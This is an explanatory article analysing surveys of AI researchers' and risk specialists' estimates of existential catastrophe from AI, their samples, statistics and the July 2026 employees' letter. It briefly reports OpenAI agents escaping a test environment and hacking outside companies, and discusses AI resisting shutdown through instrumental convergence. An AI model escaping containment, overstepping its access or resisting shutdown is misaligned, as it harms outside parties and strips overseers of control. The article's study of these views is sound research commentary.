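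Bostrom and Müller describe this as a difference between "theoretical" and "technical" groups, but they also report that the vast majority of people at the AGI conferences did technical work. It may be more accurate to say that people who chose to attend a conference about the nature or future of AI were more worried than people selected for their publications.

Different expectations about timing don't explain the gap. The philosophers and theorists expected HLMI at almost the same time as the Greek researchers and the highly cited authors. All three groups also gave similar median probabilities, between 50% and 60%, that machines would greatly surpass humans within 30 years of HLMI. Yet the philosophers and theorists thought an existential catastrophe was two to three times as likely as the other two groups did.

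Chance may explain part of the differences between these groups. If the answers were as spread out as those in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the gap between the philosophers and the highly cited authors would arise by chance about one time in fourteen, but the gap between the AGI attendees and the highly cited authors would almost never arise that way.

The people running the survey could also have affected the result. Müller had organised the Thessaloniki conference, he and Bostrom were both involved in the Oxford ones, and the invitation mentioned Bostrom's forthcoming book on superintelligence. The AGI attendees answered about ten days after meetings that partly concerned AI risk. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher famous for his criticism of AI and a keynote speaker in Thessaloniki, refused to answer what he called "such a biased questionnaire". Bostrom and Müller pressed 28 non-respondents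 to reply, but only three did, and the paper compares their expected dates for HLMI but not their views on catastrophe.

The figures predate almost all the systems that people worry about today, and the same four groups might answer very differently now.

### People who work on existential risk

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small event for leading figures in work on existential risk, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The 59 people who agreed to have their answers published gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%, compared with 5% and 16.2% among conference authors in the 2023 AI Impacts survey. The lowest of the 59 answers was 5%, the same as the conference authors' median.

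The attendees' answers varied widely, though, from 5% to 95%. The standard deviation was 24 percentage points, almost the same as the 23 points among conference authors. Specialists in the subject seem to give higher estimates than other researchers but to disagree with one another about as much.

The two questions also differ. The Summit question did not mention AI, so it covered nuclear war and engineered pandemics as well, which should raise the answers, but its deadline of 2100 should lower them. Respondents also disagreed about what disempowerment means. One didn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still shaped events after today's kind of human had gone. Another put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. The median of 25% therefore partly reflects futures that some people in the field would not call catastrophic.

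The organisers warned that most people who attend such an event already think the risks deserve their attention. Some attendees also answered after reading the agenda and other attendees' memos, which argued for particular priorities. The survey gives a fair idea of what one influential community thinks, but people who study AI safety and find the risk small would rarely have attended.

Attendees gave high risk estimates but wanted more resources for only some parts of the problem. Forty-three of the 59 wanted the existential risk community to put more into preventing people from using AI to seize power. Opinion leaned slightly towards spending less on preventing misaligned AI from taking over by itself. Asked to choose up to three areas that most needed significantly more resources, only 15% included technical safety research. This is consistent with 70% of conference authors wanting society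 to give safety research a higher priority, because attendees were dividing the resources of a community that already spends heavily on it.

An earlier survey of specialists found similarly high numbers. In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group known for its pessimism about advanced AI, sent two questions to about 117 people, most of whom worked on long-term AI risk at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, a philanthropic funder or university research centres. Forty-four answered. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been, first because humanity did too little technical safety research, and second because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. The median answers were 20% and 30%, and the means were about 30% and 40%.

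Comparing the 30% with the Summit's 25% doesn't show that specialists have become calmer, because Bensinger set no deadline and, as one respondent pointed out, the wording could cover a wonderful future that might have been far better. Answers again varied widely, with one person putting both chances at about 2% and another putting both above 95%.

Bensinger, who works in the field himself, had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would give more than a 10% chance to a claim similar to the one in the first question. Only 11 of the 19 respondents in that group (58%) did so.

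### AI experts and superforecasters

Other studies have compared specialists with superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 169 participants who discussed their forecasts in four stages. According to Hadshar, who wrote up the results with the Institute, 29 AI experts gave a median 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while 88 superforecasters gave a median of 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, the medians were 12% and 2.13%.

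The experts' 3% covers only extinction, while much of the Summit's 25% may be disempowerment. The tournament's experts also weren't typical AI researchers. Across all fields, 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. The effective altruism movement treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity.

The two groups' other predictions don't settle which of them is right about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared forecasts with outcomes for the 38 questions that had been decided. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, while the experts had given 8.6%. But across all 38 questions the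 two groups were about equally accurate, and the accuracy of individual participants had no significant correlation with their estimates of existential risk.

The Forecasting Research Institute's newer expert panel, LEAP, gives some idea of how much the disagreement depends on the expected speed of progress. In mid-2026, the Institute asked panellists for the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of people by 2100. The median expert said 2% if AI was still only a capable assistant in 2030, but 10% if it could by then match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. If two researchers accept these numbers and consider only these two scenarios, one who gives the fast scenario an 80% chance should estimate the risk at 8.4%, and one who gives it a 10% chance should estimate it at 2.8%. Their risk estimates would differ by a factor of three,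 although they disagree only about speed.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that, without any assumption about speed, the panel's experts gave a 2% chance of such a catastrophe by 2050.

LEAP also asks people from several professions the same questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) found no systematic differences between computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy specialists. This is some evidence that professional background doesn't strongly affect people's views, but the early questions were mostly about AI's progress and effects on society, and people who agree about those could still disagree about catastrophe.

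| Group | Year | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference authors | 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI, no deadline | 5% |
| Bensinger's respondents | 2021 | A drastically worse future because AI doesn't do what its deployers intended | 30% |
| Summit attendees | 2026 | Extinction or disempowerment from any cause by 2100 | 25% |
| Tournament AI experts | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
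| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| LEAP experts | 2026 | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |

### Where risk specialists rank loss of control

"AI risk specialist" can also mean someone who studies discrimination, fraud or privacy. The 272 experts in the Delphi study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, came from this wider field. Each had at least two years in a relevant role or three substantial publications on AI risk and governance. Of these, 125 counted misalignment among their areas of expertise.

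Misalignment was not among the five risks that the experts considered most severe. Those were dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, the concentration of power, and false information. If current practices continued, the experts put the chance of misalignment causing a catastrophe by 2030 at about 17%, compared with 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 12.8% for false information. (A catastrophe in this study could fall far short of extinction.)

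The order of the top five risks in this ranking means little, because their average severity scores ranged only from 3.44 to 3.49 on a five-point scale. The category of dangerous capabilities also included harm from misaligned systems, so it probably included some of the fear of losing control. The experts scored severity only for risks they knew about, so different specialists judged misalignment and misinformation, for example. A difference between two scores could therefore reflect a difference between the people who gave them.

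Everyone did choose their three greatest concerns from the full list of 24 risks. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by the concentration of power with 23.5%. Dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality each received 21.6%. If the choices had been spread evenly, each risk would have received 12.5%, so the most common concern was only about twice as popular as it would have been with no agreement.

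Specialists in AI risk therefore do not all share the concerns of the people at the Summit, though many in both groups worry about humans using AI to gain power. The term "AI safety experts" is unclear unless the writer specifies which kind.

### Controllable tools and uncontrollable agents

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field surveyed 111 people to examine more directly which factors are associated with concern about AI risk. Most were authors at the NeurIPS conference, and the others included PhD students and some of Field's personal contacts on LinkedIn. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship where Field did the project. Field e-mailed 1,090 people, and about 10% responded.

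Field gives the share of safety researchers as 9.3%, which matches only eight people out of 86. All nine of their average scores on the belief questions are multiples of one seventh, so those scores probably come from only seven people.

Participants rated their agreement with nine statements, and Field describes two worldviews made up of beliefs that tended to go together. People who see AI as a "controllable tool" tend to believe that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People who see it as an "uncontrollable agent" tend to believe that advanced systems will develop a drive to preserve themselves and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. These worldviews are also associated with how soon participants want AGI. On a five-point scale, agreement that we can always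 turn off a badly behaved AI averaged 3.4 among people who wanted AGI soon and 1.8 among people who never wanted it.

Field found that the statements cluster into two worldviews, but a participant can agree with statements from both. Of all participants, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (78% in the paper's abstract), and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least 20% must have agreed with both. These views can be compatible, since a researcher may think that newspapers exaggerate the danger and still want colleagues to take it seriously. The 77% is therefore not the share of these experts who expect a catastrophe.

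Field also asked how well people knew certain terms, including instrumental convergence, the idea that capable systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate goals. For example, a machine built to cure cancer and one built to win at chess would both do better if they had more computing power and nobody switched them off, so both might resist being switched off even if nobody gave them a survival instinct. This idea is central to many arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous by default.

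According to the abstract, only 21% of participants had heard of instrumental convergence. This seems to be a mistake, because in the detailed results 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Another 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, which leaves about 16% who knew a little. Field's broader point still holds, since most of these researchers knew little about a basic idea in AI safety. It is less clear how much it matters that they didn't know the term. 51% of participants believed that advanced systems would develop drives for self-preservation and control, so many of them must have accepted something close to the idea without knowing the term well.

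People who knew the terms were somewhat more worried. Those more familiar with instrumental convergence were less likely to believe that catastrophic risks are overstated, though the correlation (−0.23) accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. The contrast was sharper for scalable oversight, methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Of the people familiar with it, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. But only about a quarter of participants knew the term, so the 15% represents perhaps three or four people.

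The few safety researchers could account for much of the link between familiarity and concern. Their agreement with the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated averaged 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics. If they also scored two points higher than everyone else on familiarity, they alone would produce a correlation of about −0.15, even if familiarity and concern were unrelated among the other participants. Field would need to report the correlation without the safety researchers to show that ordinary machine learning researchers worry more when they know more.

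### Learning, self-selection and social pressure

Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from not knowing the safety literature than from disagreeing with it. If so, teaching the arguments to randomly chosen researchers should raise their concern, and the increase should last. Researchers who know the arguments well but work outside safety should also be about as worried as safety researchers.

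Self-selection would produce the same correlation, but with concern leading to knowledge. Students who already fear AI would read more about it, learn what instrumental convergence means and look for jobs in safety, while those who found the first article silly would stop reading. If so, future safety specialists should be more worried than their classmates even before they study the subject, and teaching the arguments to randomly chosen people should have little effect on how worried they are.

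Social pressure could also raise estimates. A researcher who puts the risk at 0.1% may find it awkward to say so in an organisation that exists to prevent an AI catastrophe. If so, people would give lower estimates when answering anonymously, and their estimates would move towards those of their new colleagues when they changed jobs. Social pressure can also lower estimates. One researcher who took part in a 2020 survey of safety specialists recalled feeling uneasy about answering honestly, because high numbers might make the field look a bit weird. That unease may be much stronger in a mainstream computer science department.

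All three could be true at once. Someone might choose the field because of a vague worry, become more worried after reading the arguments, and then settle on an estimate close to their friends'.

Existing surveys give a few hints. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists. According to Bostrom and Müller, about half of those who answered a question on the risk that machines would eventually take over human affairs called it "negligible", and most of the others called it "substantial". Hardly any safety literature existed then, so people could reach opposite views without it. In Bensinger's survey, respondents from MIRI gave much higher probabilities than the others. Staff at the other organisations presumably knew the same arguments, so differences in familiarity with them probably don't explain the gap. Selection or the influence of colleagues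 is more plausible. But only five respondents identified themselves as MIRI staff.

Researchers could get better evidence by following a few hundred graduate students from before they choose a research topic until several years afterwards. It would suggest self-selection if those who went into safety were already more worried at the start, and learning or social pressure if their risk estimates rose only later. To separate learning from social pressure, researchers could randomly offer some students a full course on the arguments without placing them among safety researchers. They could also randomly assign specialists to answer anonymously or under their own names. Nobody seems to have done these studies yet.

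### Do the arguments change minds?

Field ran a small experiment in which participants rated the nine statements before and after reading one of four short texts, assigned at random. Stuart Russell's text explained the alignment problem, Bill Joy's warned generally about new technologies, and Leopold Aschenbrenner's gave a dramatic account of the near future. The fourth, a *Wired* article about preventing misuse of AI, mentioned neither AGI nor extinction and served as a baseline.

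Participants' views moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. They found Russell's text the most convincing. Field sees the lack of a clear shift as evidence that the two worldviews are robust, and suggests that people may be defensive about their beliefs.

The experiment was too small to show that. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 0.7 points on the five-point scale, comparing all three warnings with the baseline would reliably detect only differences of about half a point or more. Even if the whole correlation of −0.23 came from learning, becoming one step more familiar with instrumental convergence would lower agreement that risks are overstated by only about 0.2 points, which Field's test would probably have missed. Reading a text for less than five minutes is also a poor substitute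 for years of study.

The Harvard event in March 2026 had a longer presentation and a clearer result. Nate Soares spoke for 13 minutes, then discussed the arguments and objections with Greg Kestin for about 35 more before audience questions. Kestin and Soares found that the average estimate of existential risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who described their knowledge as expert, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

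We would expect this if arguments matter most to people who haven't heard them. But there was no comparison group that listened to a different talk, and people may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, even in an anonymous poll. They may also have moved back toward their earlier estimates within a week.

The answers from before the talk are a bigger problem for the learning explanation. Attendees who knew a lot about the arguments gave no higher estimates than those who knew little. People interested enough to attend seem to have been concerned without knowing much about the arguments, which fits self-selection. But we can't learn from this audience about researchers who would never go to such a talk, and theirs are the views the learning explanation most needs to account for.

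Longer discussions have also left wide disagreements. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters had months to read the experts' reasoning, and their median estimate for extinction was still about an eighth of the experts'. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in which 22 people who disagreed about the danger discussed it together. The concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Lack of exposure to the arguments is a poor explanation for such a large gap, since both groups had chosen to spend time debating them.

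## Industry and university researchers

Where researchers work could also affect how dangerous they think AI is. Companies pay people well to build AI systems, which gives staff a reason to play down the risks, but staff may also learn about new dangers before anyone else. Surveys usually compare universities with "industry", a category that includes both people who predict supermarket sales and people who train the world's most capable models. Field and colleagues use the term "frontier AI company" only for five developers of the most advanced language models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Surveys have found little difference between the views of industry and university researchers on the dangers of AI, but interviews and a public letter suggest that many people at frontier companies are seriously worried.

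### Small gaps between firms and universities

In the UCL survey, researchers in firms were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. O'Donovan and colleagues chart the answers, but their text gives no percentages or statistical test result for this difference. The statement covers all risks together, so the answers can't show whether a respondent thinks people worry too much about job losses but too little about engineered pandemics.

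Researchers' main worries also differed somewhat by employer. In firms, 7% named hype and 9% named jobs, compared with 4% and 7% in universities. Almost none of those in firms named environmental harm (0%, compared with 2% in universities and research organisations).

The UCL team used a z-test to compare percentages, and called a difference significant if chance would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time in groups of that size. The differences on hype and the environment were significant, with a reported probability of 0.00002 for each. The team gives no probability for jobs. If most of the respondents outside universities and research organisations worked in firms, chance would produce a gap of at least two points on jobs about one time in fifteen, so the gap may be due to chance.

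Both probabilities are 0.00002, and the paper gives the same figure for an unrelated comparison about privacy, so one or more of them may be a copying mistake. But a rough calculation from the published percentages also indicates that the gaps on hype and the environment are unlikely to be due to chance.

O'Donovan and colleagues don't report whether worry about existential risk differed by employer. If 6% of researchers in firms and 3% of those in universities had named it, the test would almost certainly have detected the difference. But they present only selected results, so the lack of a reported difference is weak evidence that none exists.

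Hype was a more common worry among researchers in firms, and also among people who didn't think AGI was inevitable. Many of the researchers in firms may therefore be people who doubt that AGI is inevitable and work at ordinary companies, where they have to deal with other people's exaggerated expectations of AI.

Among the language researchers in the 2022 NLP survey, 73% worked in universities and 22% in industry. Michael and colleagues found that academics were much more likely than industry researchers to say that private firms have too much influence over the field. Their paper gives no breakdown by employer for the statement that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe, but it lists the ten strongest correlations between people's backgrounds and their opinions. The correlation between employer and the catastrophe statement is not on the list, so it can't be much above 0.19, the weakest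 one listed. That limit is loose, because a 17-point gap between academics and industry researchers on another statement gave a correlation of only 0.21, so a 15-point gap on catastrophe could have gone unlisted. With only about 72 respondents from industry, chance could easily produce a ten-point gap.

GovAI's 2019 survey provides the most direct comparison. Researchers in universities and industry gave almost identical ratings to the importance of value alignment and of preventing critical failures, such as a power cut lasting several days or a trillion-dollar market crash. Given the sample size, the true gap on value alignment is unlikely to be more than about a quarter of a point on a scale from 0 to 3. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* also charts average answers by workplace to the question about giving safety research a higher priority, but the GovAI team doesn't describe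 any difference in the main text.

| Survey and topic | Universities | Industry | Could chance explain the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCL: hype is the main worry | 4% | 7% | Very unlikely |
| UCL: jobs are the main worry | 7% | 9% | Possibly |
| UCL: the environment is the main worry | 2% | 0% | Very unlikely |
| UCL: companies should train models only on works whose creators gave permission | 47% | 43% | Yes, according to the UCL team |
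| NLP: private firms have too much influence | 82% | 58% | Unlikely |
| NLP: the field should draw more on other disciplines | 85% | 68% | Unlikely |
| GovAI: importance of value alignment (0 to 3) | 2.36 | 2.38 | Easily |
| GovAI: importance of preventing critical failures (0 to 3) | 2.57 | 2.53 | Easily |

### Who is missing

The surveys reach university researchers much better than company researchers. The UCL team chose arXiv partly because researchers in companies use it, but 77% of their respondents worked in universities or research organisations. The other 23% included government staff as well as people in industry.

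GovAI's respondents were more likely than its non-respondents to work in universities (80% vs. 68%), but about equally likely to work in industry (35% vs. 36%). The shares exceed 100% because some people had jobs in both. Researchers who worked only in industry seem to have been less likely to respond than those with jobs in both. The GovAI team also notes that product-focused researchers may publish less at the top conferences, in which case they would not have received an invitation.

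Surveying too few industry researchers would matter little if they gave nearly the same answers as academics. Suppose half of all AI researchers work in industry but only 23% of a survey's respondents do, and worry about existential risk is two percentage points more common among industry researchers. Correcting the balance would raise the overall figure by 0.27 × 2, or about half a percentage point.

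The frontier companies are a bigger problem, because surveys combine their staff with everyone else in industry. If one in ten industry researchers worked at a frontier company, and 30% of them named existential risk compared with 3% of the others, the average for industry would be 5.7%, which would hide the much higher share at frontier companies.

### Interviews with 25 researchers

Field and colleagues tried to reach that group directly in their 2025 interviews with 25 people, which lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven of the people worked at frontier companies, and four had previously done so. Nine were academics, ranging from PhD students to professors, three worked elsewhere in industry, and two worked for nonprofits.

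The interviews were about AI systems that do AI research. If each system could build a better successor, progress might accelerate until it no longer needed human help, a scenario called an intelligence explosion. Twenty interviewees ranked automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. People in 18 interviews gave as a reason that it would amplify all the other risks, and people in 17 feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it.

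Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth. Most researchers at frontier companies saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research through steady improvements, while academics more often expected major obstacles. One PhD student doubted that language models could produce groundbreaking ideas, partly because nobody can tell in advance which ideas those will be. But the two groups' views overlapped. A professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, and a researcher at a frontier company expected the change to be gradual. At least four of the nine academics must have been among the 20 interviewees who considered automated research a leading risk, since only 16 interviewees worked outside universities.

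Every interviewee at a frontier company reported regular discussions of these scenarios at work, and some said that their leaders encouraged the discussions. But one PhD student said that people who raise the subject in universities risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

Interviews like these can show that a view exists inside frontier companies and why people hold it, which a survey with fixed answers can't do well, but they don't measure how common the view is. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed 25. They found seven of the 25 by searching for papers on topics such as intelligence explosions, eight through conference workshops, including one on self-improving models, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. They tried to include critics, but people who write about a danger or attend workshops on it are more likely than others to take it seriously.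 The share of all AI researchers who rank automated research among the worst risks is probably well below 20 in 25.

The small number of interviewees in each group also makes the comparison between employers unreliable. Even if all seven researchers at frontier companies had held an opinion that only five of the nine academics shared, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in eleven. Field identified the themes without a second person to check them, and used Anthropic's model Claude to sort interviewees' positions for the charts.

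### The employees' letter of July 2026

Far more employees of AI companies made their views public on 28 July 2026. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories to *Pacing the Frontier* that day, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 five days later. The signatories see a real risk that AI progress will accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They want the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace.

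Not all signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* were researchers. A copy of the list from the first day includes a recruiter, a content producer and an account executive, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Of the signatories, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. A total of 267 signatories were anonymous.

The number of signatures doesn't show what share of employees agree. Andrew Trask estimated the share who had signed, using the companies' staff numbers on LinkedIn. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes Trask's estimates of 9.8% at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind, or about 4% overall. These figures are rough. The DeepMind percentage is probably too high, because the signatories include people from other parts of Google, such as its cloud business. The LinkedIn totals also include all kinds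 of staff, so the share among researchers could be much higher.

Even with an exact count of employees, the letter wouldn't be a survey, because employees could sign it but had no way to record disagreement. The 96% who didn't sign include people who disagreed, people who agreed but disliked the wording, and people who never saw the letter. The letter therefore doesn't show either that 96% of employees are unconcerned or that AI company employees in general want a slowdown.

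The letter is worded to attract people with different views. It doesn't mention extinction or ask for an immediate slowdown. Thezvi, who supports the letter, considers this a strength because people can sign without accepting any particular view of the danger. Nate Soares of MIRI complained that the phrase "emerging risks" could mean anything from today's security failures to the replacement of humanity. The signatories' comments also vary. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that we must coordinate to slow down in order to survive, while Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, didn't know whether slowing down would ever be necessary.

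A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Some people may also have signed because of that incident.

The letter is still good evidence that some people who understand AI fear it could outrun human control. Over a thousand people at AI companies, including some of the most senior scientists, endorsed the statement that it could.

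### Money and inside knowledge

One common explanation of company researchers' views is that their salaries and shares lead them to play down the dangers of their companies' products. Another is that they become more worried because they see powerful systems before the public does.

If money shapes researchers' views, industry researchers should be less worried than academics, especially about harms that their employers cause. Some survey results fit this. Industry researchers more often thought that the public worries too much, hardly ever named the environmental harms of AI, and were less critical of private companies' influence. But 58% of the industry researchers in the NLP survey thought that private firms had too much influence, and in GovAI's survey industry researchers considered value alignment just as important as academics did.

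The letter is harder to explain if pay keeps people quiet about the risk of losing control of AI, since in it the chief executive of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist warn publicly about that risk. However, money can also encourage alarming statements. Some sceptical interviewees told Field and colleagues that frontier companies have an incentive to exaggerate what their systems can do because they depend on investors, and a warning that AI may soon improve itself also advertises the product. The interviews provide some evidence that this isn't the full explanation, since the lab researchers spoke anonymously and described similar conversations among colleagues, where there was no investor to impress.

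Signing the letter was also less risky for its signatories than protesting against their employers would have been. Thezvi reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Rules that apply to every company would not put any one company at a disadvantage, so companies could support the letter out of both fear and self-interest.

If inside knowledge raises concern, people at frontier companies should be more worried than people at ordinary firms, who see roughly what academics see. The evidence broadly fits this. One former frontier researcher told Field and colleagues that people inside the labs had watched systems improve quickly for years and seen many arguments that progress would stall proved wrong.

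But access to unreleased models can't easily explain the signature counts. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic both work with some of the most advanced systems in the world, yet the share who signed was three times as high at Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive and several of its co-founders signed, which may have encouraged their staff, and the company has long attracted people already concerned about safety. Interviewees at frontier companies described similar self-selection, saying that strong believers in rapid progress often leave universities to join the labs.

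Academics also face professional pressures. One frontier researcher thought they avoid discussing these scenarios for fear of losing funding, and a professor said that colleagues expect criticism as a sign of expertise. Professional pressures may therefore influence academics' lower concern as well as the labs' higher concern.

Academics may in future have to judge the danger of AI by studying weaker systems than the ones lab staff use. Seventeen of the 25 interviewees expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the systems that are best at coding and AI research for their own use. By a stricter count in the same study, ten of the 20 who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep these systems internal.

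## Seniority, gender and country

A few surveys compare AI researchers' answers by seniority, gender or country. In the 2022 NLP survey, women and members of underrepresented minorities were more likely than other respondents to find a catastrophe plausible. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, respondents who had studied in Asia gave a higher median chance of extinction than those who had studied in North America or Europe. There is very little evidence on whether senior researchers worry more than junior ones, or on what researchers working in China think. Many of the groups contain fewer than a hundred people, so some of the reported differences are probably due to chance.

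### How chance produces differences

The 5% test of significance that the UCL team used is a reasonable standard for one comparison, but a long questionnaire allows hundreds. Suppose that men and women hold exactly the same views and an analyst compares them on 20 independent questions. Each comparison has a 95% chance of correctly showing no significant difference, so the chance that all 20 do is

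0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

The analyst therefore has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference where none exists. Readers who see only that result can't tell whether the difference is real.

The usual remedy is to require stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. The GovAI team used Holm's method, which starts with the difference that chance is least likely to explain. With 20 comparisons, that difference has to meet a threshold of 5% ÷ 20, or 0.25%. The next has to meet 5% ÷ 19, and so on. Once a difference fails, the analyst treats it and all the weaker ones as unproven. Small but real differences often fail too.

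The NLP survey by Michael and colleagues had 32 statements and up to 69 background categories, from gender to Twitter use. Pairing each statement with each category gives as many as 2,208 comparisons. Even if background had nothing to do with opinion, about 110 of those would pass the usual 5% significance test by chance.

### Seniority

Most of the evidence on seniority concerns who answers surveys, not what they think. One common measure of seniority is the h-index, the largest number *h* for which a researcher has *h* papers with at least *h* citations each. A researcher whose six papers have 50, 18, 9, 6, 5 and 2 citations has an h-index of 5, because five of the papers have at least five citations each.

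In GovAI's 2019 survey, respondents had an average h-index of 14.4, compared with 19.7 for non-respondents. A typical respondent had roughly 520 citations, compared with roughly 850 for a typical non-respondent. According to *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, people with a higher h-index were less likely to respond even after the team allowed for employer, region and other background. Grace and colleagues found that respondents to the 2016 AI Impacts survey were also less experienced, with an average of 8.6 years in the field, compared with 11.1 for non-respondents. Highly cited researchers were also less likely to respond in 2023.

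The lower response rate among highly cited researchers probably had little effect on the 2023 survey's mean estimate of extinction risk. Suppose a quarter of the researchers invited were highly cited, they responded 69% as often as the average, and their mean estimate was 10% while everyone else's was 17.5%. The survey's mean would then be 16.2%, as it actually was, and correcting for the missing senior researchers would lower it only to 15.6%. The correction could be larger if senior researchers who ignore surveys think differently from those who answer them, but nobody has measured whether they do.

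The NLP survey, by contrast, leaned toward senior researchers, perhaps partly because the team personally invited the most prolific authors. Faculty and senior managers made up 41% of its respondents. Students made up 35%, though they were 53% of ACL members. Comparing this survey with the machine learning surveys therefore partly means comparing researchers at different career stages.

Direct evidence on senior researchers' opinions is scarce. Career stage does not appear among the NLP survey's ten strongest links between background and opinion, but senior respondents could have differed from the rest by up to about 18 points on the catastrophe statement without making that list. Respondents with long publication records were more likely to think that most NLP research is of dubious value, but the catastrophe statement was not a prominent part of that pattern. In GovAI's survey, Zhang and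 colleagues found that neither citations nor years since a first degree significantly predicted when people expected human-level AI, though someone can expect such machines soon without fearing them. The 2023 team published a breakdown of opinions on the long-run outcomes of HLMI by employer, region and amount of prior thought, but not by career stage.

In Bostrom and Müller's older survey, the highly cited authors and the members of the Greek AI association gave nearly the same average chance of existential catastrophe, but each group had fewer than 30 people.

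Public statements by famous researchers don't show what senior researchers in general think. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning. Hinton and Bengio signed the May 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, while LeCun considers the risk effectively zero. Counting more famous researchers wouldn't help, because the count would include only those who chose to speak publicly.

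Suppose there are 2,000 senior researchers, of whom 600 are very worried and 1,400 are not. If 5% of the worried ones sign public statements and 0.5% of the others publicly object, newspapers can quote 30 worried researchers and seven unworried ones. Readers would think a large majority were worried, when the worried researchers are outnumbered by more than two to one. If the unworried researchers were more outspoken, worry could look much rarer than it is.

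### Women and underrepresented minorities

In the NLP survey, 46% of women and 53% of people who considered themselves part of an underrepresented minority in the field found an AI catastrophe plausible, compared with 36% of all respondents. Of the 327 respondents, about 82 (25%) were women and about 85 (26%) were minorities, or slightly fewer after leaving out those who took no side. The margin of error for each of these two groups is about 11 points.

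The overall figure includes women and minorities, so comparing either group with it understates how much they differ from other respondents. If 46% of women agreed, about 33% of the other respondents must have agreed, a gap of 13 points. The same calculation for minorities gives about 30% agreement among all other respondents, a gap of 23 points.

Chance would produce a gap as large as the one for women about one time in thirty. The survey had 32 statements, so we would expect about one such gap even if women and the other respondents agreed about everything. The result for minorities is much stronger. Chance would produce it less than one time in a thousand, and it would remain statistically significant after a correction for 32 statements, but not after one for all 2,208 possible pairs. However, it is one of ten links at least that strong, and we would expect only one or two by chance,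 so most of the ten are probably real.

The two results may partly reflect the same people's answers. Women are a minority in NLP, so some of them probably counted themselves as members of an underrepresented group.

Women and minorities might agree with the statement more often because they are more afraid of AI systems escaping human control, or because they expect more harm from the way people build and use AI. Michael and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. They suggest that these respondents doubt society's ability to manage dangerous technology because existing technology has harmed their groups more than others.

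Women's answers to other statements mostly support this explanation. People who fear losing control of AI usually think highly of its abilities, but only 37% of women thought a model trained on text alone could understand language, compared with 58% of men. Among all respondents, those who doubted this were also less likely to think recent progress was leading to AGI. Women were more critical of human conduct, with 74% calling it unethical to release a system that people can easily misuse, compared with 53% of men. They were also more concerned about the carbon footprint of large models (78% against 51%).

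However, the catastrophe statement is about decisions made by AI systems, which seems to exclude deliberate misuse. Respondents worried about human conduct may instead have been thinking of people who rely on faulty systems for important decisions. The women who found a catastrophe plausible may also not be the ones who doubted that models understand language. Michael and colleagues don't discuss how minority respondents answered these other statements, so the explanation is less certain for that group, which had the larger gap.

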